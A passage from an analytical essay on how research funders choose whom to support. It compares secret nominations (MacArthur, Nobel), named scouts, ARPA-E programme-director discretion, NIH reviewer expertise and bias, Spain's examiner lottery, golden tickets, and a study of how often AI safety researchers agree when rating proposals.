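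The two official reasons apply to different people. A nominator mostly writes praise, which is fairly safe to publish. Evaluators have a stronger claim to permanent secrecy, because one who doubts a colleague's work may later need that colleague's vote on a grant. Lobbying is a bigger problem for nominators, but only while they can still nominate, so the foundation could publish their names some years after they finish. Former nominators would then face awkward conversations with colleagues they had passed over, and some experts might refuse to serve.

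### What it hides

Outsiders can't find out whether a fellow's nominator was a former supervisor, a close friend or a stranger who admired a book. The MacArthur Foundation's *Five Myths About MacArthur Genius Grants* answers the charge of secrecy by noting that the foundation's website explains the selection process, but that explanation doesn't show whether nominators favour their own students.

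Staff do know who nominated whom, so they could notice a nominator who keeps proposing friends. But changing nominators frequently, though it widens the search, makes each one less accountable, because someone who serves for a few months has little reason to worry about their future standing with the foundation. An SFF Speculator has more reason to worry, because a poor grant can shrink the Speculator's next budget.

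The foundation says that nobody can arrange a fellowship for a particular person, which is probably true given how many people have to agree. But the results can be narrow even if nobody intends it, as the men's referrals in Malawi were.

### The foundation's reviews

The MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Fellows Program* summarises the program's first full review, which the foundation's own director of evaluation wrote in 2013. Of 704 fellows, 300 answered a survey, and 93% of those reported better financial stability and 88% more opportunity to express their creativity. Both results are what one would expect from a large sum of money with no conditions.

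The evaluator also interviewed 62 people connected with the foundation, of whom only five were nominators. A notable share of the interviewees, including board members, thought the selection process lacked transparency.

The evaluator ruled out measuring the award's effect against a comparison group, saying that no suitable group existed. Nominees who narrowly missed winning seem an obvious choice. Most of them don't know they were considered, so disappointment couldn't affect their later work. Some would win in later years, and it is hard to compare a poet's output with a chemist's, but the foundation already has the nominees' files. Such a study would measure the fellowship's effect on the people who receive it, but not whether nominators find better people than an open call would.

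A second review ran from 2022 to 2024, and outside firms did much of the work. Carruth writes in *Continuity and Community* that it reached nearly 5,000 people, including almost half of the 955 living fellows. The MacArthur Foundation reports that nomination and selection need no major changes. Carruth writes in *Reflections and Results from Our Fellows Strategy Review* that the process has hardly changed in more than forty years. Fellows can say a lot about what the award did for them, but the selection process worked for them, and people whom no nominator thought of have no way of knowing that.

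### Where the fellows come from

The fellows' backgrounds are public and give some idea of where the nominators look. Kaba (2020), in *MacArthur Fellows, 1981-2018*, examined 1,014 fellows, almost 63% of whom were men. Of the 965 highest degrees Kaba counted, 306 (32%) came from the eight Ivy League universities, including 119 from Harvard.

The fellows' first degrees are more widely spread than their highest degrees. *Does Alma Mater Really Matter?* (Conrad, 2015), an article the foundation reprinted, reports that 918 fellows had attended 315 institutions, and that one in five had graduated from a college that accepts more than half of its applicants. Harvard's share of the same group was 72 fellows, or 8% (Education Week, 2015), compared with 12% of the highest degrees in Kaba's count. The difference may arise because future fellows meet future nominators in graduate school, or because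 advanced study is concentrated in fewer places.

Small liberal arts colleges produced 14% of the fellows but less than 2% of American graduates. Conrad credits their broad curriculum and close contact with teachers. Their students may also be more likely to choose academic or artistic careers, where nominators tend to look.

The MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Fellows by Location at Time of Award* (2014) lists 859 fellows who lived in the United States when they won. New York, California and Massachusetts had 467 of them, more than half, and five states had none. Massachusetts had 107 fellows, while Texas, which has nearly four times as many people, had 10.

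Much of this clustering happened before anyone nominated the fellows. Time's *Mobility Among Highly Creative People* (2014) reports that 79% of fellows born in the United States had left their home state by the time they won, compared with 42% of college-educated Americans. HuffPost's *Most MacArthur 'Geniuses' Live In California Or New York* counts 65 fellows born in California and 185 living there. Scientists move to strong universities, and artists to cities with other artists. Don Mitchell, a geographer who won in 1998, told Site Selection (2024) that he thought the pattern largely followed population, and that state figures hid as much as they revealed.

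To find out whether nominators are responsible for the 32% of fellows with Ivy League degrees, someone would have to compare the fellows with the unsuccessful nominees. If 32% of all nominees also had Ivy League degrees, the committee would have left the share unchanged, whereas if only 15% did, the committee would have raised it. The foundation could publish such totals without naming anyone.

### Nobel nominations, opened after 50 years

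The Nobel Foundation also keeps nominators secret for at least 50 years, after which its statutes allow it to disclose nominations (von der Heyden, 2024, *Selection and Placement of the Scientific Elite*). For the science prizes, committees invite nominators, including every former laureate, and then consider the people those nominators name.

*Effects of homophily and academic reputation in the nomination and selection* (Gallotti and De Domenico, 2019) used the archive to study about 17,000 nominations for the five original prizes from 1901 to 1965. Candidates whom a former laureate supported in their first year were on average three and a half times as likely to win as other candidates. Those without a laureate's support needed 2.75 times as many nominations in their first year to do equally well.

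Gallotti and De Domenico conclude that the committees gave laureates' opinions extra weight. The committees may have done so, but the same gap could appear if they had never looked at the signatures. Suppose 35% of the people laureates nominate have done outstanding work, compared with 10% of other candidates. If half of the outstanding candidates win and nobody else does, laureates' candidates win 17.5% of the time and the others 5%, the same ratio. To separate laureates' influence from their good judgment, researchers would have to compare candidates whose work was equally good, but they have no agreed way to measure quality.

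Another of their tests is weaker than it looks. They found 363 laureates in the largest connected group of nominators and nominees, compared with about 315 when they reassigned the prizes at random. But winners had received about five nominations each, compared with two for other candidates, and could nominate others after winning. For both reasons, laureates would be connected to more people even if the committees ignored prestige.

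#### Similarity between nominator and nominee

Gallotti and De Domenico looked for homophily, the tendency to prefer people like oneself, in the 15,668 nominations for which they knew the sex of both the nominator and the nominee.

| Nominations by | For women | For men | Share for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 56 | 173 | 24% |
| Men | 740 | 14,699 | 5% |

If sex had made no difference, women would have nominated women only about 12 times. Gallotti and De Domenico conclude that both sexes favoured their own equally, but the table can't show how much each sex contributed. All four numbers differ from what chance would produce by about 44 nominations, and this match follows almost automatically from the totals. The test also combined the five prizes. If women were active mainly in literature and peace, both as nominators and as candidates, some of the pattern would reflect the subject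 rather than a preference.

Women were only 1.8% of the nominators, so their choices hardly affected the total. If women had made half of the nominations, and men and women had each nominated women at the rates in the table, about 15% of nominations would have gone to women instead of 5%. This is a rough guess from 229 nominations, but it shows why the choice of nominators can matter more than their instructions.

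Nominators also favoured people from their own country. The share of nominations that stayed within a country was 38 percentage points higher than expected by chance, given how many nominations each country made and received. The excess was 44 points in medicine and in literature, and 28 in physics. Some nominators may have been patriotic, and others may have known their compatriots' work better, but the archive doesn't show why they chose the people they named.

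#### How an early advantage lasts

Gallotti and De Domenico built a model to show how such preferences can persist. A nominator in the model supports a candidate if

B × merit + (1 − B) × similarity ≥ threshold,

where merit and similarity run from 0 to 1, and B is the weight the nominator gives to merit. In one simulation B is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.18. A candidate from the nominator's own group has a similarity of 1, so they score at least 0.8 and always get support, even with no merit at all. A candidate from the other group has a similarity of 0 and needs a merit score of at least 0.9.

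In Gallotti and De Domenico's simulation, men win most of the prizes for a long time when all the first nominators are men. Their advantage lasts longer if past winners automatically become nominators, as Nobel laureates do, and weakens if younger nominators are chosen. The simulation shows how an early imbalance can reinforce itself, but it doesn't measure how biased the real nominators were, because Gallotti and De Domenico chose the weights themselves.

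Von der Heyden, who studied physics and chemistry nominations up to 1969, found a less closed system. Nominators preferred candidates from institutions about as prestigious as their own. But there was no clear ranking of institutions by how often their nominators' candidates won, and newer organisations had an advantage. Members of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awards both prizes, had a privileged position as nominators in the early decades, but it later faded. The two studies are compatible, because a laureate's personal reputation may count for more than the name of their university.

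Since 2019 the Nobel committees have asked nominators to consider diversity in geography, gender and topic. Under the 50-year rule, outsiders can't see how the nominators responded until about 2069, when most of the people hurt by a bad nomination will have died.

### Scouts with public names

Some newer science programmes use scouts, as venture capital firms do. One is the Hypothesis Fund, which pays for very early-stage basic research. When it started in 2022, 17 scouts had 12 months and $300,000 to award, according to the University of Illinois' *New Funding Effort Will Deploy a Corps of Scientist ‘Scouts’* (2022). UMass Chan Medical School (2023), where a researcher won one of the grants, says the scouts find projects and recommend them to the fund. The fund names its scouts publicly, and in October 2025 it introduced two new ones, Roseanna Zia and Dipti Nayak (Hypothesis Fund, 2025).

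The University of Michigan's medical school copied the idea for its own staff and published detailed rules in Michigan Medicine's *Research Scouts*. In the first year, 24 scouts put $3.2 million into 46 projects. For 2025, the school planned to give up to 20 scouts $150,000 each to spend on one or two projects within a year. People could volunteer to be scouts by sending a CV and a three-minute video to a panel.

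The school names its scouts on its website and, to discourage lobbying, makes anyone who approaches a scout directly for money ineligible. Researchers can still submit an idea through the school's research office or present it at a pitch event. A single medical school can enforce this rule more easily than a national foundation could, but the rule shows that a funder can discourage lobbying without keeping its scouts anonymous.

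Michigan's scouts also can't fund anyone they have worked with on a grant proposal in the past five years, and the school discourages them from funding people in their own department or immediate research area. These restrictions prevent a good deal of favouritism, but they rule out many of the people a scout knows best. A similar rule covering mentors would have stopped Evan Hubinger from funding Timaeus. In alignment, where many people have worked together, a strict version might leave the best-informed scouts with almost nobody to fund.

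Schmidt Science Fellows pays scientists who have just finished a PhD $110,000 a year for up to two years, and uses universities as nominators. Its *FAQ* says that it invites more than 100 institutions each year and lists their contacts publicly. Its *2027 Call for Applications* requires candidates to be nominated by the institution awarding their PhD before they write an application. Candidates therefore know whom to ask for a nomination, but they can make their own case to the fellowship only after their university has picked them.

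### Nomination compared with open application

| Programme | Who puts a candidate forward | Does the public learn who? | What a hopeful candidate can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Fellows | invited nominators | never | nothing |
| Nobel science prizes | invited nominators, including all laureates | after 50 years | nothing officially |
| Michigan Research Scouts | scouts | yes | submit an idea or pitch at an event |
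| Schmidt Science Fellows | invited universities | yes | ask the university, then apply |
| Guggenheim Fellowships | the candidate | not applicable | apply |

Being nominated takes candidates much less time than applying. New Music USA's *2013 Guggenheim Fellows Announced* (2013) reports 175 awards from some 3,000 applicants, so about 94% of them applied without success. A MacArthur nominee spends no time at all, but nominators and evaluators write letters for thousands of candidates, most of whom will never win.

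Nominators can reach people who would never apply because they are too modest or busy, or don't think their work is the kind that wins awards, while applications reach people whom no nominator knows. MacArthur's results show that a nomination system can find people in many occupations and still draw a large share from a few universities. But open competitions can favour insiders too, as Mowshowitz saw at SFF. We can't tell which method finds a wider range of people without comparable figures for those each programme rejected.

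Because candidates can't apply, they also can't explain what they would do with the money. MacArthur looks for people whom the award would help most, but it has to learn this from a nominator, who may not know that a nominee is about to lose a laboratory or has an unpublished idea.

Open application makes a funder easier to hold to account, because rejected applicants know they were turned down. They can ask for reasons, compare notes and complain if the winners all seem to come from one department. People rejected by MacArthur's selectors usually can't, because they don't know they were considered. A foundation that never hears from the people it misjudged can easily believe its process works well.

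There seems to be no study that compares the later work of people chosen through secret nominations with that of similar people chosen from open applications. Comparing Guggenheim and MacArthur fellows wouldn't answer the question, because the two programmes differ in the size of their awards and the kind of people they look for. A funder could make a better comparison by filling some places each way, with the same selectors judging every file, and having the later work assessed by people who don't know how each person was chosen. MATS could test references in a similar way. The funder would also learn how many of the people chosen from open applications had never been mentioned by a nominator.

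## Individual discretion and panel review in public research funding

Public agencies come closer than private foundations to testing whether one trusted judge chooses better than a group. Most rely on peer review, in which outside experts score each proposal and the agency funds the best-scoring ones until the money runs out. A few let one official choose, sometimes after experts have given scores that the official may ignore. Researchers can then see where the official and the experts disagreed and how those projects turned out. In Spain, a lottery once decided which candidates for professorships faced an examiner who knew them.

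### Programme directors at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy, is an American agency that funds risky energy technology. Its programme directors are technical experts on three-year terms, so they have little reason to choose safe projects to protect a long career there. Each director designs a programme around one problem, such as making cheaper batteries for electric cars. Outside experts score the proposals from 1 to 5 on impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan, and applicants can reply to criticism. The programme director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

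Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the directors chose 31%. To measure how often directors overruled the reviewers, the paper counted a funded project as "promoted" if selection by score alone would have excluded it. For a director who funded nine proposals, that meant any project outside the nine with the highest average scores. Of 165 completed projects, 55% were promoted. The share would have been about 69% if directors had ignored the scores, so they gave the reviewers some weight but often disagreed with them.

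Among proposals with the same average score, ARPA-E directors tended to prefer those that divided the reviewers. A high top score helped a proposal and a low bottom score did it little harm, so a proposal with scores of 5, 3 and 1 would usually have had a better chance than one with three 3s. This resembles the S-process, where one enthusiast can be enough to get a proposal funded, except that an enthusiastic ARPA-E reviewer has no money to allocate and must convince the director.

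The directors' choices were related to reviewers' scores for merit and impact, but had almost no relationship with their scores for a team's qualifications. The directors seem to have used their freedom to back ideas more than reputations, although some may have formed their own view of the teams. The directors also knew things the reviewers didn't. A typical reviewer saw about six proposals, too few to notice that a programme already had several similar battery projects. Some directors knew which reviewers were always harsh and discounted their scores.

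The promoted projects did about as well as the others on early measures of progress.

| Early result | All projects | Gap for promoted projects | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −6 points | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +3 points | −20 to +25 |
| Progress towards a market, such as private investment | 32% | +3 points | −14 to +20 |
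| Any of these | 75% | +4 points | −10 to +18 |

The gaps are adjusted for programme, award size and type of organisation. The intervals are wide enough to include a substantial advantage or disadvantage. Projects that directors had funded despite an especially low score from one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, but Goldstein and Kearney made 15 comparisons of this kind, so that result could be due to chance.

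Even an exact tie wouldn't prove that the directors chose better than the reviewers, because nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have produced. The same is true of the applicants MATS turned away. Suppose 45% of promoted projects succeed, and so do 45% of the high-scoring ones that the director kept. The records would look the same whether the rejected high scorers would have succeeded 35% of the time, meaning the director improved the programme, or 60% of the time, meaning the director damaged it.

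ARPA-E also aims to transform the energy system, which takes decades, and the study ended only six years after the oldest projects began. Kearney invests with a firm that supports some companies ARPA-E has funded, but this possible conflict of interest is not much of a worry because the results are modest.

ARPA-E's directors had reviews to read, but the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most fields, once let its staff make small exploratory grants with no outside review. New Things Under the Sun's *Can taste beat peer review?* discusses both the ARPA-E study and a 2013 evaluation of these grants by Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander. They judged the programme successful at supporting transformative research, based on citations, a survey and interviews with experts. This evidence can show that staff backed some important work, but not that a panel would have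 rejected it. The better argument for the programme is that a small grant costs little if it fails, while a full review might cost a large fraction of the grant.

### Expertise and bias at the National Institutes of Health

Panel decisions still involve personal knowledge, because some members will know an applicant's work. Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) examined whether these reviewers improve decisions at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Related reviewers work on similar subjects but need not be friends.

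Applicants with related reviewers may win more often because they are better scientists or because they are getting favours. To separate the two explanations, Li used the fact that NIH panels have permanent members, who carry more weight, and temporary ones. Li compared applicants cited by one permanent member with applicants cited by one temporary member. The appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* shows that the two groups are similar in quality, so if the first group wins more often, the permanent members' influence is the likely reason. Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, an account of an early draft of the paper, reports that each related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 3%.

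Li then needed to know whether that influence helped the right applicants. She measured the quality of each proposal by the publications that came out of its preliminary data. Scientists usually publish those results whether or not they get the grant, so she could measure rejected proposals too. In simplified form, the chance of funding is

a + b × related + c × quality + d × (related × quality),

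where "related" is 1 if the applicant has a related reviewer and 0 if not. Bias shows up in *b*, which raises the chances of good and bad proposals equally. Better information shows up in *d*, which makes the decision depend more on quality.

An invented example shows how the two can work against each other. Suppose 20 of every 100 proposals are excellent.

| Reviewers | Excellent proposals funded | Others funded | Share of grants that are excellent |
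|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 25% | 15% | 29% |
| Related, biased only | 35% | 25% | 26% |
| Related, better informed only | 37% | 12% | 44% |
| Related, both | 42% | 20% | 34% |

Li found that related reviewers were better informed and more biased. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?* shows that their decisions tracked later citations more closely than other reviewers' did. Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, concluded that the benefits of expertise tend to outweigh the harm from bias, and the published version says they do so "weakly". An agency that replaced knowledgeable reviewers with impartial but less informed ones might therefore make slightly worse choices.

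The benefit comes with a disadvantage for other applicants. In the last row of the example, related reviewers fund about 24 proposals in 100, compared with 17 for unrelated ones, and with a fixed budget the extra grants would otherwise go to applicants whom no panel member has cited. Li told Love that scientists who expect bias may put less effort into their research and applications. The American Economic Association also reports the worry that a student at a rural institution might never enter a field that looks "clubby". Comparing submitted proposals can't measure that loss.

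Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. If members of a close-knit field cite each other generously, a reviewer from that field can predict citations well without being a good judge of science.

In a trial by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, reviewers who didn't know who had written the proposals gave lower scores to those near their own field. Experts may notice more faults when they can't see the name, or they may be less forgiving of work they could have done themselves. If so, hiding names would remove some favouritism while keeping the expertise. In *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, Franzoni (2025) has registered a trial that randomly assigns reviewers to proposals near to or far from their expertise, to test whether closeness makes their predictions more accurate.

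### Spanish professors and examiners drawn by lot

In the 1990s, Spanish universities gave about 93% of their tenured posts to internal candidates. The government tried to end this favouritism with national examinations, which ran from 2002 to 2006. Officials chose each committee's seven examiners by drawing numbered balls from a drum, so it was a matter of chance whether a candidate's old supervisor was on the committee.

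Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, used the lottery to measure how much a connection helped a candidate. Their 2012 draft covers 967 examinations and follows candidates' research for five years afterwards. There were about ten candidates for each post, so someone with no particular help had roughly a 10% chance of getting one.

| Examiner drawn | Increase in chance of promotion | Chance, starting from 10% | Later research, compared with others promoted |
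|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis adviser or co-author | 78% | 18% | worse |
| Colleague at the same university | 35% | 13.5% | worse |
| Looser tie, such as an examiner from a thesis defence | 19% | 12% | better |

Having an adviser or co-author on the committee helped a candidate as much as a large improvement (one standard deviation) in their research record. If examiners applied the usual standard but knew more about these candidates, the ones they promoted should go on to do research at least as good as others', whereas if they lowered the standard, that research should be worse. Judging by the later research, advisers, co-authors and colleagues seem to have lowered the standard, while examiners with looser ties seem to have recognised ability that strangers missed.

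Close colleagues may have known about qualities that publications don't show, such as a willingness to help others. Zinovyeva and Bagues doubt that this explains the whole advantage, because examiners said in a survey that publications mattered most. Conflict-of-interest rules did little to reduce the advantage. Of the 832 professors whom the lottery assigned to judge their own former doctoral students, only 22 stood down, about the same rate as among other examiners.

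Li's related reviewers were probably more like the loosely tied examiners than the advisers, since they knew the applicant's work but didn't necessarily have a stake in the applicant's career. That could explain why closeness was slightly useful at NIH, while the closest ties were harmful in Spain. The rewards also differed, because a grant ends after a few years, but a professor may work alongside the person they promoted for decades.

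An alignment researcher's mentor is in a similar position to a thesis adviser, but the bias may be smaller because a mentorship of a few months is a weaker tie than a doctorate. The Spanish results suggest leaving the decision to someone who has read the researcher's papers, or heard them defend an experiment, but has never supervised them. This won't always be practical in a small field.

### Golden tickets

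A golden ticket combines individual discretion with panel review. It lets each panel member guarantee funding for one proposal per round, even if everyone else on the panel objects. Since each reviewer has only one ticket, they can't use it on every proposal they quite like.

Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, explains that reviewers who use the ticket before seeing their colleagues' opinions can't be swayed by them, but may waste it on a proposal that would have been funded without it. If they wait until after the discussion, they waste fewer tickets but may be discouraged from using one when they hear that everyone else dislikes the proposal. Feliciani suggests asking reviewers to explain why they expect the panel to reject the proposal and why it should be funded anyway.

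The Villum Foundation in Denmark uses golden tickets in its Villum Experiment, which supports unorthodox research. Under the rules in the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), three members of an international panel of 21 independently rate each proposal without knowing who wrote it. Each member has one golden ticket, a decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one. Staff check CVs only at the end, to disqualify unsuitable applicants. Reviewers therefore use their discretion to back a proposal without vouching for the applicant, and they can't easily use the ticket to help a friend unless they recognise the friend's idea.

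Results are scarce. The Villum Foundation has funded Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review*, which also covers the golden ticket. Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider (2025) analysed 2,041 applications from 2017 to 2021 in *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* and found that women were slightly less likely to win, mainly in the life sciences. The gap disappeared after they allowed for differences in discipline and experience. The study shows that unequal results can remain when reviewers can't see applicants' names, but it doesn't test the golden ticket.

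The United States is adopting golden tickets without waiting for results. Feliciani knew of no public report on NSF's experience as of October 2025. COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities* says that an August 2026 White House report recommended golden tickets and noted a pilot in NSF's technology directorate. Granted's *NSF Grants* (2026) says that an NSF memo of 10 September adopted tickets that let a single reviewer rescue a proposal. NSF has publicly promised that a new Office of Metascience, which will study how well funding methods work, will expand successful initiatives and end the others.

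Testing whether golden tickets work could take decades. Suppose they double the chance of a major success from 5% to 10%. A study would need about 430 grants made with tickets and 430 made without them to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A panel of 21 can use at most 21 tickets a round. If half go to proposals that would have won anyway, each round adds about ten useful cases, and one annual programme would need more than 40 years to collect enough. Several agencies could pool their results if they kept the same records. Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, argues that nobody can properly judge most proposed reforms now, because funders run so few experiments and have no accepted way to measure the quality of research.

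### Pressure on the person who decides

Supporters of peer review often defend it as protection against corruption and political influence. A minister who wants to steer grants can more easily put pressure on one official with discretion, through that official's superiors, than on many independent reviewers. This protection matters less at a private fund, where the donor is entitled to have preferences.

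NIH is now giving its staff more discretion. In 2026 it proposed hiding reviewers' scores and rankings so that programme officers, the staff who manage grants, would consider proposals more broadly. *NIH Plan To Keep Peer-Review Scores For Grants Secret Draws Concern* (SEJ, 2026) reports fears about transparency and political interference. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by a scientist who serves on NIH panels, argues that something similar may already have happened. The success rate fell from about 20% to about 13% in the 2025 fiscal year. NIH used to fund nearly every proposal ranked in the top 9%, but that threshold dropped to 4%. When money is this short, staff have to choose among proposals that the panel thought excellent, whatever the official rule is.

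NSF is moving in the same direction. It used to require at least three reviews for most proposals. The University of Utah's *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process* describes a new minimum of two, one of which NSF staff can write. The National Science Board (2026), which oversees NSF, found that programme directors are essential and said they should have more power over decisions. It also wanted NSF to document how it builds its portfolio and to track outcomes consistently. Tonko (2026), a letter from members of Congress, warned that other changes to NSF's award rules would let ideology drive research.

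Good records make discretion easier to defend. Goldstein and Kearney could study ARPA-E only because the agency had kept the scores its directors overruled. An agency that hides scores from its staff could still store them and publish them later, without names, alongside the results. If staff were systematically rejecting excellent proposals on politically awkward subjects, comparing the two would help reveal it.

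### How often alignment researchers agree

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how much experienced AI safety researchers agree about which research is worth doing. They needed human judgments for comparison to test whether AI models can judge proposals. They recruited ten researchers from MATS and Constellation, an AI safety research centre. An AI system wrote 135 proposals for experiments, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

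Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals against the scores of researchers who had not been in the same discussion.

| Preferences counted | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final test | 77% |

The final test includes only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores would favour the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time, even if a different person had scored each one. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. These researchers could therefore recognise a clear difference in quality. On ordinary pairs, they agreed barely more often than chance, and discussion helped only when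 they were already confident.

Agreement also isn't accuracy, because nobody carried out the proposed research. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently has a chance *p* of choosing it, two researchers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 77% then implies that each is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% implies about 62%. Adding panel members improves accuracy slowly. A majority vote among three people who are each right 62% of the time is right about 68% of the time, and among five about 72%. Researchers who trained together may also share mistakes, in which case they would agree more often without being right more often.

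The low figure for ordinary pairs may overstate the problem. One AI system wrote all the proposals, so many were probably similar in quality, and the researchers sometimes judged subjects outside their expertise. They also knew nothing about who would do the work. A grantmaker who can ask about an applicant's past experiments has more information. Even so, a proposal's success in the Future Fund's open call may have depended a good deal on which two people read it first.

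Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to attribute 17% of disagreements to someone misreading a proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work, both of which a careful panel can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. When reviewers disagree for these last two reasons, an average score hides a choice between two bets, and a funder might do better to let one researcher pursue each.

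### Big successes, few failures or equal treatment

The better method depends on what the funder wants. Suppose a steady project has an 80% chance of producing one unit of good, and a bold one has a 5% chance of producing 30 units. On average, ten steady projects produce 8 units and two of them fail. Ten bold ones produce 15 units on average, but there is a 60% chance that all ten fail. With 100 bold projects, the chance that all of them fail falls to less than 1%.

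A large funder looking for rare successes should therefore accept many failures, but a panel may prevent this. *Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance* reports an experiment in which scientists read mock reviews of proposals, and the risks in those reviews predicted the scientists' scores better than the strengths did. A director who can ignore low scores has a better chance of funding bold work, but must also be good at picking it. In the example, bold projects do better than steady ones only if more than about one in 37 succeeds. It would take more than 200 grants to distinguish a director whose bold projects succeed 5% of the time from one whose succeed 2% of the time, so a few impressive successes are weak grounds for trusting anyone with a large budget.

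A funder that mainly wants to avoid failures, or whose grants could do harm, should give more weight to the lowest score. At ARPA-E, a low score from one reviewer was the only kind that came with clearly worse early results, and even that evidence is thin. The funder could require an answer to every serious objection before releasing money. This would protect against an enthusiast who has missed a danger, but it could let one stubborn reviewer delay a good project.

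A fair process gives equally good applicants equal chances, whoever reads their work. The Spanish lottery gave every candidate an equal chance of drawing a given examiner, but a candidate whose adviser was drawn did much better than an equally good rival who drew strangers. The advantage from looser ties was also unfair in this sense, even though it led to better appointments. Hiding applicants' names and barring their close associates from reviewing reduces the problem, but the funder then loses some of what those associates know.

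Taxpayers can reasonably insist on equal treatment even if it means missing a few brilliant projects. Donors spending their own money have more freedom to back one person's judgment, but applicants still need to know whether a decision reflects that person's judgment or the field's. If a fund says it chooses projects because one evaluator loves them, a rejected researcher can reasonably try another evaluator. She may abandon a good idea if the fund presents one person's opinion as the verdict of the whole field.
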